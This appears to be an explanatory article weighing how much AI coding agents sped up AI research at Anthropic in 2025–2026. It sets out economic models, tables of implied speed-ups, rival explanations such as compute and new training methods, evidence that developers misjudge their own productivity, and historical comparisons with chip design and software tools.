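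LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) reads the November report as evidence against METR's conclusion. The post points out that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at one company, a similar speedup should be visible at the other.

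This is a reasonable objection, but the number of experiments doesn't measure progress either. Researchers could be running larger or better-chosen experiments. A shortage of compute would also produce this pattern, since agents can write the code for an experiment much faster than the company can find chips to run it on. eWeek notes that OpenAI's compute had also grown substantially when experiments per researcher reached a record in August, so nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

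### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, tried in July 2026 to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Kwa starts from a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, reading and discussing results:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

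In the model, researchers can replace code with other work to a moderate degree. Changing this assumption barely changes the total gain, which stays between 2.7 and 3.1. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers would spend less of their time coding, and AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to have produced eight times the code. If the two are good substitutes, researchers would code nearly all day, and each hour would need to be only four times as productive.

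But this works only because M is about eight. With the third-quarter figure of 45, the same equations give results from 3.7 to 12 across a moderate range of substitutability, so we can infer less about research from the newer, larger figure.

The code may also be less valuable than it used to be. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about two. People also write things they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing a project's progress. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but notes that others at METR disagree.

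### Working backward from a doubling

Cotra starts at the other end. If progress at Anthropic has doubled because of AI, how much faster must its researchers be working?

Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Suppose overall progress is F times as fast as before, and algorithms used to supply a fraction a of it, measured in logarithms. Algorithms must then improve

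s = 1 + (F − 1)/a

times as fast as before. If F is 2 and algorithms supplied half to two-thirds of progress, s is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers can't improve algorithms without compute to test their ideas. If labor has a weight w in this work and compute has the rest, researchers need to be

u = s^(1/w)

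times as fast. With equal weights, w is ½ and u is the square of s, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. The table begins with a case near the middle of that range and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Algorithms improve | Researchers work |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, algorithms supplied two-thirds of it, equal weights | 2.5 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
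| Progress is 3 times as fast | 4 | 16 |
| Algorithms supplied two-fifths of progress | 3.5 | 12 |
| Labor has a weight of 0.55 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Compute for experiments is 50% above its old trend | 2.5 | 4 |
| Compute and labor are complements (ρ = −0.4) | 2.5 | 11 |
| Compute and labor are strong complements (ρ = −1) | 2.5 | Impossible |

The answer depends most on the size of the overall speed-up, going from about 2 to 16 across METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The last row assumes that compute is so tight a bottleneck that even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of algorithmic progress. Anyone who accepts that assumption has to conclude that METR's estimate is too high or that something other than AI caused much of the speed-up.

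Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, as in the growth equation, so keeping up a doubled pace takes more and more help from AI. By October, the necessary speed-up might have been around tenfold. Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up Anthropic's employees reported for themselves. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

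Speeding up the researcher is also a demanding standard. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a fourfold speed-up with giving employees four hours for every hour that passes, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. In April 2026, it called a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

The table combines Kwa's and Cotra's calculations to estimate how much acceleration the code figures would imply. It uses a labor weight of 0.55, which Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and assumes that algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress.

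| Quarter | Code per person, compared with before 2025 | Researchers' speed-up | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 times as fast |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 45 times | 6.7 | 2.2 times |

The average over the year is about 1.6, lower than METR's main estimate but within its interval. AI coding could therefore explain much of the speed-up, but probably not all of it. It could explain very little in late 2025, which agrees with METR's view of that period. The last row is the least reliable, for the reasons Kwa gives. Any benefit from the summer's coding would also take months to reach a finished model. However, the calculation counts only AI's help with code.

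### Other explanations for the speed-up

More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation for the faster progress, especially since Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models during this period. METR had data on training compute, including the compute for reinforcement learning, and says it is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. dprkay still finds it hard not to see a jump with Mythos, because Mythos Preview scored so much better than Opus 4.7, the smaller model that followed it. But a single jump can't explain all of the faster progress, since the unreleased models that came afterward also improved faster than the old trend. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

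New training methods are harder to rule out. After METR's assessment came out, the writer nostalgebraist argued on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may just have learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

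This fits the public scores well, including the best score across all companies, which has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the trend in its scores changed. METR also judged that AI was the main reason progress was still fast in October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. One Anthropic researcher, whom METR quotes as "L", favored a different explanation, but readers can learn only that it was a "non-AI factor".

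Hiring may have helped too, and one researcher called it probably the biggest factor. But AI companies were already hiring very quickly before 2025, so hiring could cause an acceleration only if they hired faster than before or the new people were unusually good.

Tuning models to the tests could also raise scores without making the models equally better at other work. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and all its figures concern tasks with clear answers. One of METR's explanations for the 1.4 is that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If so, their scores may understate what they can do. That wouldn't by itself explain why the scores began to rise faster, but a change in how closely Anthropic tuned its models could.

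These alternatives make it less likely that AI by itself caused a doubling than METR's headline suggests. AI probably contributed a good deal by the summer of 2026, but outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of better training methods.

### Developers misjudge their own speed

Researchers who say AI makes them much faster may be wrong about the size of the gain, or even about whether there is one. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterward, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR found that tasks had taken 19% longer with it. METR also gave an AI agent some of the tasks to do alone, and found that its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

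The slowdown itself is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and the developers had less practice with them. But people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as those developers did by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, the fourfold gain they reported in the spring would be about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate, and the 12-fold gain of October would be about eightfold. There is no good reason, though, to expect the error to stay the same size.

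METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that it couldn't trust the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Those developers probably gained the most from AI, so the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

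The refusals are a sign that AI had become useful, or at least that people enjoyed working with it. They also leave surveys as the main source of evidence, and surveys can be badly done. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

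### Earlier tools that helped to improve themselves

Like AI, some earlier technologies helped build their successors. In the nineteenth century, engineers used precise lathes to make the parts for more precise lathes. Early steam engines made their own fuel cheaper by pumping water out of coal mines.

Computers are a closer comparison. Intel's engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor by hand. It was released in 1971 and had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion, and nobody could design or check them without software running on earlier chips. This feedback loop has lasted for half a century, but transistor counts didn't start doubling faster. In the late 1990s, the industry group Sematech estimated that chip complexity was growing 58% a year and designers' productivity only 21%. Companies covered the difference by hiring more designers.

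Software has helped to produce software since the 1950s. Fortran and later the internet both made programmers faster, but people still did most of the thinking. Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, translated formulas into machine instructions and cut the number of statements a programmer had to write by a factor of about 20. Productivity rose by less than that, because programmers still had to decide what the program should do and find out why it didn't work. The internet let thousands of strangers work on the same program. Volunteers built the Linux operating system this way from 1991, and it now runs many web servers.

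AI differs from these cases because it can do more of the research and because researchers can use each improvement sooner. Chip design software took over layout and checking, while AI agents write code, run experiments, look for errors and summarize the results, and each new model tends to be better at all of these. A new chip takes two or three years to design, whereas Anthropic's staff can start using a new model as soon as the company releases it internally, sometimes months before the public can. One researcher cited by Brinsa says staff now test many more ideas than they did when each one took a day or two to program.

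People still choose most of those ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its acceleration was mainly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". By the fall, METR had found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although some researchers had seen "signs of life". As long as that is true, AI speeds up its own development much as chip design software did, but it does a larger share of the work and the delay is much shorter.
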